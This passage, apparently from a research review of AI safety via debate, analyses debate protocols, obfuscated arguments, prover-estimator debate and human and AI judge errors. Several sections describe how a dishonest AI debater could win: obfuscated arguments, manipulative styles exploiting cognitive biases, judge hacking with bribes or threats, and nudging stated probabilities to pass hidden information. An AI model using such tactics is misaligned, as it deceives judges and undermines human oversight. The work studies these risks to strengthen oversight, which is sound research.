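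Condon, Feigenbaum, Lund and Shor showed that every PSPACE problem has a debate in which the judge reads only a constant number of the debate's bits, as Drucker (2011) explains in *Efficient Probabilistically Checkable Debates*. This older theorem seems even stronger, but its count leaves out any bits of the question that the judge reads, which debate query complexity includes.

A judge who reads 23 bits relies on Bob to have searched all the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many bits the judge would need if the debaters had limited computing power or the protocol included human judgements.

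### Choosing sub-claims at random

Writing out a whole computation may be impossible when a claim rests on a hundred sub-claims, each of which rests on a hundred more. Alice could break the claim down one level at a time, but then Bob might know that the claim is false without knowing which sub-claim is false. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that he can sometimes still win by choosing one at random.

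Suppose Alice and Bob agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 do, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false sub-claim. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers meet the standard, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 2% chance of finding it.

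The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too fragile, as measured by its fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that every set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. For 66 papers out of 99, a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 gives a sensitivity of 66/17, or about 3.9. The sensitivity is 50 for 50 papers out of 99, and 100 for an argument that needs all of its 100 sub-claims to be true, like the safe bridge with 100 bolts.

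At each level of the debate:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. She loses if her answers don't support the claim under a rule agreed in advance.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity. Alice loses if it is above a limit ρ.
3. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and the debate moves on to it.

After d levels, a person judges the one remaining sub-claim.

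If Alice's claim is false, correcting all her false answers would change the conclusion, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1. The total weight of all the answers is at most ρ. Bob therefore picks a false one with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, and catches Alice with probability at least 1/ρ^d over a debate of d levels. He only needs to understand the structure of her argument. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a breakdown of the claim that stays within the limit ρ and can answer every sub-claim she states.

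With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob is guaranteed to catch a false claim at least once in 64 debates on average. A single win for Alice might have a likelihood ratio of only 64/63, which would raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 50.4%. If Alice wins 191 debates in a row about the same claim, with fresh random choices each time, the ratio is at least 20, and the reader can be about 95% confident. By comparison, checking every sub-claim at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each step would take 970,299 judgements.

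This improves on the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* for a reader with only one question, because the earlier protocol's guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions. Bob's winning strategy in that protocol can also depend in a complicated way on how Alice lies. In the new protocol, playing honestly is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other side does.

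Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. Suppose a tree has three levels, each with a sensitivity of 4, and a different question at the end of every branch. Bob and the judge together then need at least 58 human answers, real or predicted, to reach the right verdict 95% of the time. Doing better would require some knowledge of how human judgements relate to one another.

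### Correct by the oracle's standard

In every theorem that uses a human-judgement oracle, the correct answer is the one that the agreed procedure gives when people answer its questions. That answer can differ from the truth. If 75% of people would say a sound caffeine study is flawed, an honest Alice has to report 75%. If she reports 5% because she knows the study is sound, Bob can stop the debate and win. The theorems also don't show that the procedure is a good way to find out whether caffeine helps students learn.

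The tests of debate instead scored judges against an answer key. A theorem can guarantee that debaters lead a judge to the verdict she would have reached with unlimited time and patience. That verdict could still be wrong, so the errors of human judges need to be addressed separately.

The guarantees also cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater who uses the caffeine-style protocol to pass on information about an unrelated question. The protocol tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, so the debater can move each one slightly up or down and still win. Over a long debate, these shifts can convey a lot of information. A debater could similarly choose among several true arguments to influence what the judge thinks about something else. Someone who accepts the winning answer therefore shouldn't automatically accept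 what the transcript suggests about other matters.

### Replies that nobody made

A winning strategy has to succeed against every possible reply, but a transcript contains only the replies that one opponent made. The transcript therefore supports the winner only if the loser would have found a better reply had one existed, so Barnes's point about competent opponents still applies.

The halving debate shows how strong this dependence is. Suppose Alice's final number is wrong and, in each round, only one half of the disputed stretch contains a false claim. Bob has to choose that half 20 times in a row. If he chooses the other half even once, everything left in dispute is true and Alice wins. Assume also that Alice always wins when she is right. The value of her win then depends on how reliable Bob is:

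| Bob's chance of choosing the right half in each round | Chance that he catches a false claim | Likelihood ratio of a win for Alice | Reader's credence, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.000001 | 50% |
| 95% | 36% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 99% | 82% | 5.5 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 50 | 98% |

All four Bobs could produce the same transcript, with 20 choices and a correct final step.

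Repeating the debate helps if Bob's mistakes are independent. Ten wins in a row against the 95% Bob would have a likelihood ratio of about 85. But if Bob is an AI model that makes the same mistake every time, the repetitions add no evidence. Giving the losing side to a different model would be more useful, as would having someone examine a stretch that Bob chose not to dispute.

A win for Bob also depends on how well the loser played. Suppose Alice correctly claims that 1 becomes 61 after eight steps but mistakenly gives the number in the middle as 18 instead of 81. Bob can then find a false step and win, even though Alice's answer is correct.

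Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running their protocols without human judges once the AI systems have finished training. Users would trust Alice's answer as long as Bob raised no objection. That trust is justified only if training has made Bob good enough for his silence to be evidence that Alice is right, which the theorems can't establish.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* doesn't rely on an opponent. A person questions a single AI system and accepts its claim only after it passes enough checks to reach a threshold set in advance. She rejects the claim if it fails a check or if she runs out of time first. Each check must have a known limit on how often a false claim can pass it, whatever the AI system does. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on her judgement, and the calculation allows for her mistakes.

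For example, an AI system may claim that multiplying two large tables of numbers gives a third. A person can check this with a quick random test that a wrong product passes at most half the time. If the person carries out 5% of the tests incorrectly, a wrong product passes each one at most 55% of the time and passes five in a row about 5% of the time. A correct product passes all five at least 77% of the time if the AI system answers adequately. The likelihood ratio of five passes is therefore at least 15, which takes a reader from even odds to about 94% confidence that the product is correct, without her needing to know how clever or honest the AI system was.

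Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but each one also gives a true claim another chance to fail. Random checks also work badly when a false claim has only one flaw. If a conference schedule has 50 requirements and a single conflict, checking one requirement at random finds the conflict 2% of the time. It would take 149 random checks to bring the chance of missing the conflict below 5%, so the organiser would do better to check all 50 requirements. For many arguments, such as those about immigration policy, nobody knows of a check with a proven limit on how often false claims pass. Readers can still use debate for these arguments, but they then depend on an opponent who can find the flaw.

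## Checking that flaws can be found

In the last section, Bob could catch a false claim only if he knew which part of Alice's argument was wrong or had a fair chance of picking it at random. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that someone who knows an argument is wrong may neither know which part is wrong nor have a fair chance of guessing it.

### Debates about physics

The OpenAI team staged debates between people who understood a question well, with a judge who didn't. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe using problems from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short questions that confuse most people. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. (It stays the same, because the cube displaces its own weight in water and then turns into that much water.)

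One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because they wanted honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a small improvement over a baseline wouldn't have shown that.

Free-form debates didn't reach the target, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on each. Dishonest debaters were too good at evading questions. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice were denser in some places than in others. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand, then changed the subject by asking another question.

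The researchers responded by giving debates a fixed structure. Each debater supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other side's claims. If a debater disputed an objection, that objection could become the topic of the next round. Whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate.

This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity, because a debater had only 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar concept. A dishonest debater could use "the ice" to mean only the frozen water in one round and the whole cube, including the bubble, in the next.

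The remedy was cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent as it was when it made a particular statement. The copy hasn't seen the rest of the debate, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit later arguments. A dishonest debater must then either work out the details in advance, which gives the honest debater something definite to attack, or risk contradicting itself. For human debaters, the researchers proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead. They thought cross-examination helped in practice.

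### An error that nobody can locate

One tactic still worked after all these changes. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call it an obfuscated argument. It is a false argument split into many plausible steps, and neither debater can find the flaw. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but can only say that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

Making such an argument is surprisingly easy. Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that both she and Bob think has an even chance of being true, and argues:

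1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

These steps imply F, so one of them must be false. If A is false, the mistake is in step 1, and otherwise it is in step 2. Neither Bob nor Alice knows whether A is true, so neither can say which step is wrong. Alice can then defend each step in the same way, using another statement they are both unsure about. After seven rounds of splitting, she has 128 steps. Exactly one is false, and each looks more than 99% likely to be true.

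In an ordinary debate, Alice would choose subclaims that an honest debater could plausibly make. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied. They saw no easier way to find the errors than to examine every step, because even at the first few branches they could not tell which half contained the mistake.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A fast test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. If Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, Bob knows that she is wrong. But if he could reliably tell which half of such a claim was false, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to factor RSA-2048.

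Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat a debate. Bob could explain to the judge that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. If nobody can find an error in the proof that the test works, that is good evidence for the proof, whereas nobody would expect Alice's error to be easy to find. The physics arguments contained no similar clue to help the judge.

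Honest arguments in the physics debates could also be long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable. A dishonest debater could attack such an argument by saying it must contain an error somewhere, and the judge would have trouble telling this attack from an honest objection to an obfuscated argument.

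This is good evidence that the problem can arise in ordinary English, but it doesn't show how often. The team worked with a few physics questions and hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### A hundred steps

Suppose an argument depends on all 100 of its steps being right, and exactly one is wrong. Checking one step at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and a reader would need to check 95 different steps to raise that chance to 95%.

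Bob could tell her more by giving probabilities. If he thinks each step is 99% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. So he can find every step convincing and still reasonably expect the argument to fail.

The judge also needs to know how Bob thinks the errors are related. If Bob is sure that exactly one step is wrong but has no idea which, he will still give each step a 99% chance of being right, and the whole argument a 0% chance. If he thinks the steps are either all right or all wrong, he will give the whole argument a 99% chance.

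Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making Alice write out every step in advance. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument people can check may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* turns the idea of asking for probabilities into a protocol. Alice, the prover, breaks claims down. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the pieces are to be true. He never has to find a flaw. Instead, Alice has to find an error in his probabilities:

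1. Alice says whether the original claim is true, and Bob gives the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim to continue with. Bob's probability for it carries over, and they repeat steps 2 to 4.
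5. When the claim is simple enough for a person, Alice again says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and the judge answers.

Each time Alice says which way Bob is wrong, she receives

payment = weight × direction × (new value − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is +1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". In the final round, the new value is the judge's answer, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, a random draw from Bob's new probabilities determines which subclaims count as true, and the new value is 1 if the original claim would then be true. Alice therefore gains if she correctly predicts how Bob's estimates will change.

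The weights depend on a number ρ (rho), which the designers choose in advance. The final round has a weight of 1, the round before it 1/ρ, the one before that 1/ρ², and so on. Alice also gets a small opening reward that depends on how much Bob agrees with her answer. If the debate has d rounds of splitting, this reward is at most 1/ρ^(d+1). Bob loses whatever Alice receives.

Now suppose Alice uses the false 100-step argument, and neither side knows where the error is. Bob gives the original claim a probability of 0%, so she gets no opening payment. He then says that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely. This agrees with his first estimate, so Alice earns nothing in that round either. She then has to pick a step, and Bob has given each one a 99% probability of being correct. If she says this is too low, she gains 0.01 with a probability of 99% and loses 0.99 with a probability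 of 1%, which averages zero. Saying "too high" also averages zero, so Bob has stopped her from profiting on average even though he hasn't found the flaw.

The example assumes that Alice doesn't know where the error is. If she does, she can pick the false step, say that 99% is too high and get 0.99. Geoffrey Irving, one of the protocol's designers, accepted in a comment that the protocol needs Bob to know roughly what Alice knows. He expects this to hold if they are similar models and Bob can see her reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a stronger or very different model. In the theorem, Bob can consult Alice's strategy when working out his probabilities, so he could find out which step she would choose.

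### Stability

Bob could also make up doubts about a true argument. To stop this, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of having the wrong answer. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε and however the errors coincide,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

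The smallest ρ that works is the same quantity as the sensitivity that Li and colleagues use in their protocol.

Suppose a drug counts as effective if at least five of nine studies are sound and support it, and six do. At least two of those six would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 3. If each study has at most a 10% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 30% chance of changing. As before, an argument that needs all of its 100 steps has a ρ of 100. Three separate arguments, any of which would be enough, have a ρ of 1, because all three would have to fail to change the conclusion.

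With ρ set to 3 and one round of splitting, the payments protect the honest Alice in the drug debate. If Bob is honest, she gets the opening payment of 1/9, or about 0.11. If Bob pretends to be certain that the drug doesn't work, he has to doubt at least two of the six supporting studies in every combination. Even if he spreads this doubt evenly, he gives each study a one in three chance of being wrong. Alice then picks a study, says his 67% confidence in it is too low, and gains 0.33 when the judge confirms it. If he doubts the studies less, he loses the difference in the previous round for contradicting his first estimate. Bob therefore loses three times as much by lying as by being honest.

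Under the same rules, Bob can profit by lying about a true 100-step argument. He gives the claim a probability of 0% and each step 99%, as he did when the claim was false. Alice can gain only 0.01 by pointing out that a step is certain, compared with 0.11 if Bob had been honest.

Setting ρ to 100 would make honesty Bob's best strategy again, but the honest Alice would then earn only 1/10,000 per debate. Training would need on the order of 100 debates to get a useful signal, which is no better than checking the steps. Splitting the argument in half repeatedly doesn't help either, because each split has a ρ of 2 and reaching single steps takes seven rounds, which gives a combined factor of 2^7, or 128.

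### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem for honest arguments assumes that Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she might have to defend and that her splits are ρ-stable. If each condition fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, she has a strategy that earns an average of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but a fraction 2γ of them, however powerful Bob is.

The guarantee against dishonest arguments needs neither condition. For every strategy that Alice might use, Bob has a reply that holds her average payment to at most

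(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by doing more computation. In a one-split debate with ρ set to 3, an Alice who is right on 80% of questions would average at most 0.09 plus η, while an honest Alice who always met the conditions would average at least 0.11.

The bound on Bob's computation grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split, because he must consider every combination of answers. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. In practice, Alice could split a claim into only a few subclaims at a time, so the 100-way split above is only an illustration.

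The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find Bob's reply. It constructs his probabilities by repeatedly correcting whatever errors Alice could exploit, but each correction requires the right answers, which nobody has. The proof shows that a Bob with limited computing power can restrain Alice, but finding him is left to training.

Because his reply depends on Alice's strategy, the theorem uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then responds as well as possible. If Alice commits first and her two conditions hold often enough, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. (Here ε is a tolerance that the designers choose.)

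The proof requires each condition to hold on almost every question. To guarantee 95% accuracy, ε has to be 0.01, so each condition can fail on at most a fraction 0.01/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ set to 3, that is about one question in 900 for one round of splitting and one in 8,100 for three rounds. These limits are what the proof needs, and the true requirement may be looser.

The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects the main theorem, which was wrong in an earlier version because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim, so errors may coincide in any way. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and later worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on the protocol that picks subclaims at random.

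### True claims that lose

If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol treats the claim like a false one. This is the safer mistake if people act only on claims that Alice wins, but it makes a loss only weak evidence that a claim is false. Suppose the protocol accepts 40% of true claims, because the rest have no stable argument, and 5% of false ones. An acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises a reader's credence in the claim from 50% to 89%. A rejection would lower it from 50% only to 39%.

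Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) acknowledge in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments. Commenting on their post, Barnes praised the technical work but said that the protocol doesn't solve the examples from her original experiments. She wrote that refusing to believe any argument that might be obfuscated had always been an option, and that she wanted a way to tell honest arguments of this kind from dishonest ones. The stability condition rules out any argument in which errors add up, including a proof that needs every step.

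This is a serious limitation, because people often know things they can't justify with a stable argument. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can write a reasonably short argument that would justify this confidence to a layperson. An expert may rely on concepts and instincts built up over years, and an AI system may rely on patterns in its training data.

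Barnes also suggested that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving said they had proved that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible. But their post used the earlier definition of stability, so this result may not hold under the corrected one. The judge would also need a way to tell whether the evidence is independent, since three studies that use the same faulty dataset should count as one.

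A better protocol can't remove the limit by itself. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound under which an argument that depends on 100 unrelated human judgements being right takes at least 90 human answers to check with 95% reliability.

However, some fragile arguments don't need human judgement at every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and save the debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. For software, Alice could provide many tests, so that her case doesn't depend on any single one.

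It is still unclear how often obfuscated arguments would arise in debates between AI systems. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original paper had been too weak to detect the problem. The July 2026 paper leaves open how to build its protocol into training experiments with language models. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless relies on the protocol and its stability assumption.

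Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote that sketch, has proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters who can see a textbook's proof would argue to a judge who can't see it about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to explain why a textbook would be more likely to use the one it actually contains. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

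## Bounding the judge's errors

A debater can find the flaw in an argument, explain it clearly and still lose if the judge doesn't recognise it as a flaw. The gpt-oss judge, for example, approved a program after the critic had correctly warned that it would fail. The theorems don't cover this, because in them the human answer to each small question is correct by definition. A reader therefore needs to know how often judges make errors and whether a debater can deliberately cause them.

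Random error varies from one occasion to the next. A tired judge might misread a line today and read it correctly tomorrow. If judges are right more often than not, taking the majority verdict across many independent debates removes most of this error.

Systematic error has a stable cause, such as a false belief or a preference for long answers, so it recurs whenever the circumstances do. If a false intuition leaves judges with only a 45% chance of being right on a question, taking the majority verdict of 101 debates will lower that chance to about 16%.

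In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the mistaken verdicts, ended the debate after one round in 25%, and fell for rhetoric or style in only 8%. Some of these mistakes look easy to fix, and the researchers suggest making judges wait for another round after the first, or after they change their minds. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, however, most of the wrong verdicts after debates came about because the debater with the right answer argued poorly, usually by choosing the wrong quotations.

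When AI judges make errors, they tend to approve wrong solutions rather than reject correct ones. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, approvals of wrong solutions made up at least 70% of the judge's errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and format. In one set of debates about visual puzzles, all ten of the judge's errors were approvals. This bias benefits an AI system that proposes wrong solutions, and asking the same judge again wouldn't remove it.

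### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge's existing beliefs can cause systematic errors. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. In 448 debates and 448 consultancies, the judges assessed 121 factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds with access to sources, and the judges could question them. The consultant argued for the correct side about half the time.

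| Judges | Accuracy before → after a debate | Accuracy before → after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and a statistically insignificant 4.7 points for sceptics. Both groups gained about 7 points from the debates.

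The results suggest that, for mainstream judges, having an opponent protected correct beliefs more than it corrected mistaken ones. These judges went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15% of sessions under either protocol, but they abandoned a right answer in 22.9% of consultancies and only 8.6% of debates. That difference accounts for nearly all of debate's lead. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to one of these judges who had started out right, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

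Sceptics began almost as accurate as everyone else, so the test of systematic error was weaker than the labels suggest. Many claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, were too specific for a judge's general outlook to settle. Judges who started out wrong with at least 70% confidence switched to the right answer in only a third of debates, compared with 61.5% for those with at most 40% confidence.

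The judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if she was right and 0 if she was wrong. Lower scores are better. Debates scored 0.231 and consultancies 0.335. A judge who always stated 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the consultancy judges did. Stating the average success rate of 70% after every debate would have scored about 0.21, so a reader would have done better to use that rate than each judge's own confidence.

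Carro and colleagues tested judges who began with less accurate beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies and had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each pair. One pair contained the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the false statement that it had only funded exploratory research before dropping the idea. About half the judges held a true general belief about the technology, and the rest held a false one, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, 507 participants each saw only one debate or consultancy.

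In the basic debate experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 to 53 of 92 judges (p = 0.028). In consultancies, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate evidently moved more people towards the truth than away from it. However, accuracy would also rise from 41% to about 50% if everyone dropped their beliefs and guessed at random. With 92 judges, the 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing. The difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could also be chance.

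A verdict that is right 57.6% of the time gives a new reader evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. Confident judges were right more often. Among people who had read debates, including those who later deliberated in groups, 61.3% were right, which gives a ratio of 1.6. Among those at least 85% confident, 75% were right, which gives a ratio of 3, but only 27.6% of the judgments met that threshold.

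Changing a belief only on the exact point debated might not be much of a correction, so Carro and colleagues ran a cross-subtopic test, in which people read one debate and then answered a different question about the same technology. For example, people who read the supersonic debate might then answer whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the change wasn't significant (p = 1.0), and the 95% confidence interval for accuracy after the debate ran from 49% to 67%.

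Carro and colleagues take the similar final accuracy in the two experiments as a sign that the benefit transfers. But the difference in accuracy could be anywhere from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so the result is also compatible with no transfer. Someone who accepts the winning answer about the 1970s ban has little reason yet to think the debate has improved her other beliefs about supersonic aircraft.

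Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges and found that debate didn't make most of them more accurate. When the researchers gave the models no belief to adopt, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (not significant) and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than a judge who hadn't read the relevant story.

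Splitting the judges by prior belief reveals changes that the averages conceal. The researchers instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the true general belief and others to hold the false one:

| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Told to hold the true belief | Told to hold the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |

Debate pushed both groups further towards what they had been told to believe, though not in every case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy under the false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the judges to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following these instructions, so the figures are weak evidence about beliefs that a model acquired in training.

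AI judges also did well in the other study, in which Rahman and colleagues gave them the personal characteristics and beliefs of human participants. These judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people. This average doesn't show whether a debater could find the questions on which such judges fail.

### Style that moves a verdict

A debater can also exploit how people react to an argument's presentation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* using four detective stories, which suit the test because the culprit is known and the clues support more than one theory. They had AI debaters accuse either the culprit or the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty.

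The study had 68 debates. Four were ordinary, and in each of the other 64, one side's arguments aimed to exploit a known weakness in judges: giving too much weight to first impressions (anchoring), overlooking fallacies, trusting jargon or preferring length. The side using these arguments accused the culprit in half of the 64 debates and the innocent suspect in the other half. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and received a bonus for finding the culprit.

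The style moved verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side using it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which is half the effect of switching the style from one side to the other. The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used the style and 50% when its opponent did.

The estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. None was significant on its own, and the data don't show whether one style works better than another. The longer arguments also contained an extra supporting reason, so their effect may not come only from style.

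An effect of this size matters a lot when the verdict is already weak. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If only the side defending the wrong answer uses the style and accuracy falls by 8.6 points, the ratio drops to 1.06, which makes the verdict almost worthless as evidence, although every debate still looks like a normal exchange. If both sides used the style, the effects might cancel, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

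The researchers screened the altered debates before showing them to people, so the 8.6 points don't estimate the effect of an average manipulative debate. They gave each debate to six AI models and kept it only if at least one model's verdict shifted towards the manipulated side and none shifted away. This probably made the effect larger. But nobody trained the debaters against human judges or tailored the arguments to individuals, so a determined debater might have a larger effect.

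Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They present this as an effect of speaking order, but the order never varied within a story. The comparison is therefore between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

People who noticed the manipulation seemed to resist it. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and someone who has already rejected a side may be quicker to call it biased. Liu and colleagues suggest making judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies separately before they decide. Participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but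 nobody has tested whether telling judges to do this would help.

### Judge hacking and the case for juries

Judge hacking means winning by exploiting a judge's predictable errors instead of by being right. Kovařík and Carey wrote in 2019 that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. The debater could also try bribes or threats, which could work even if it couldn't carry them out, as long as the judge believed them.

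The debaters in Liu and colleagues' study used manipulative styles because they were told to. A debater trained to win could discover such styles on its own, since its reward depends on the verdict. Kenton and colleagues note that persuading an AI judge is often easier than solving the task, and other researchers have seen judge hacking during debate training.

According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, a June 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. The paper calls for solutions to this problem. Voudouris, a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also wrote *AI alignment is a human problem* with other colleagues. It lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

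A jury is attractive because one trick has to work on most of its members. If jargon impresses one juror, length impresses another and neither impresses the third, neither style wins a majority. Juries also reduce random error, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. His jury theorem assumes that jurors vote independently and are each right with the same probability p. Adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right if p is above one half, with its accuracy approaching 100%, but more likely to be wrong if p is below one half.

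For three jurors, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.6, this gives 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, or 64.8%. Jurors who all make the same mistakes gain nothing from voting:

| Jurors | 1 | 3 | 7 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each right 60% of the time, independently | 60% | 64.8% | 71.0% | 98% |
| Each right 60% of the time, always in agreement | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
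| Each right 40% of the time, independently | 40% | 35.2% | 29.0% | 2% |

Independence here means that once the truth is fixed, one juror's vote gives no information about another's. *when consensus acquits* notes that the standard theory has assumed this since Condorcet. Independence also affects how strongly a unanimous verdict supports its conclusion. If three independent jurors are each right 60% of the time and they all agree, the likelihood ratio is about 3.4, which takes a reader from even odds to 77%. If they share every error, the ratio is 1.5, which takes her only to 60%.

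AI models often make the same errors. *SLMJury* (2026) compared small AI models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-judge juries 89.61%. Three independent judges, each right 89% of the time, would have reached about 97%. Correlated mistakes eliminated nearly all of that possible gain.

Human voters did better in a study by Carro and colleagues, though the headline result overstates how much voting added. The researchers sorted the separate judgments of people who had read a debate into groups of about three and took each group's majority. Group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when they weighted votes by confidence (p = 0.028 for both).

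Most of that rise comes from the debate. Before it, individuals were right slightly less than half the time, so voting made the groups less accurate than their members, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. After it, 61.3% of individuals were right. An ordinary vote added about 1 point to that, and a weighted vote about 4. The theorem predicts about 67% for three independent jurors with that accuracy. With only 72 groups, the results are compatible both with that figure and with no benefit from voting.

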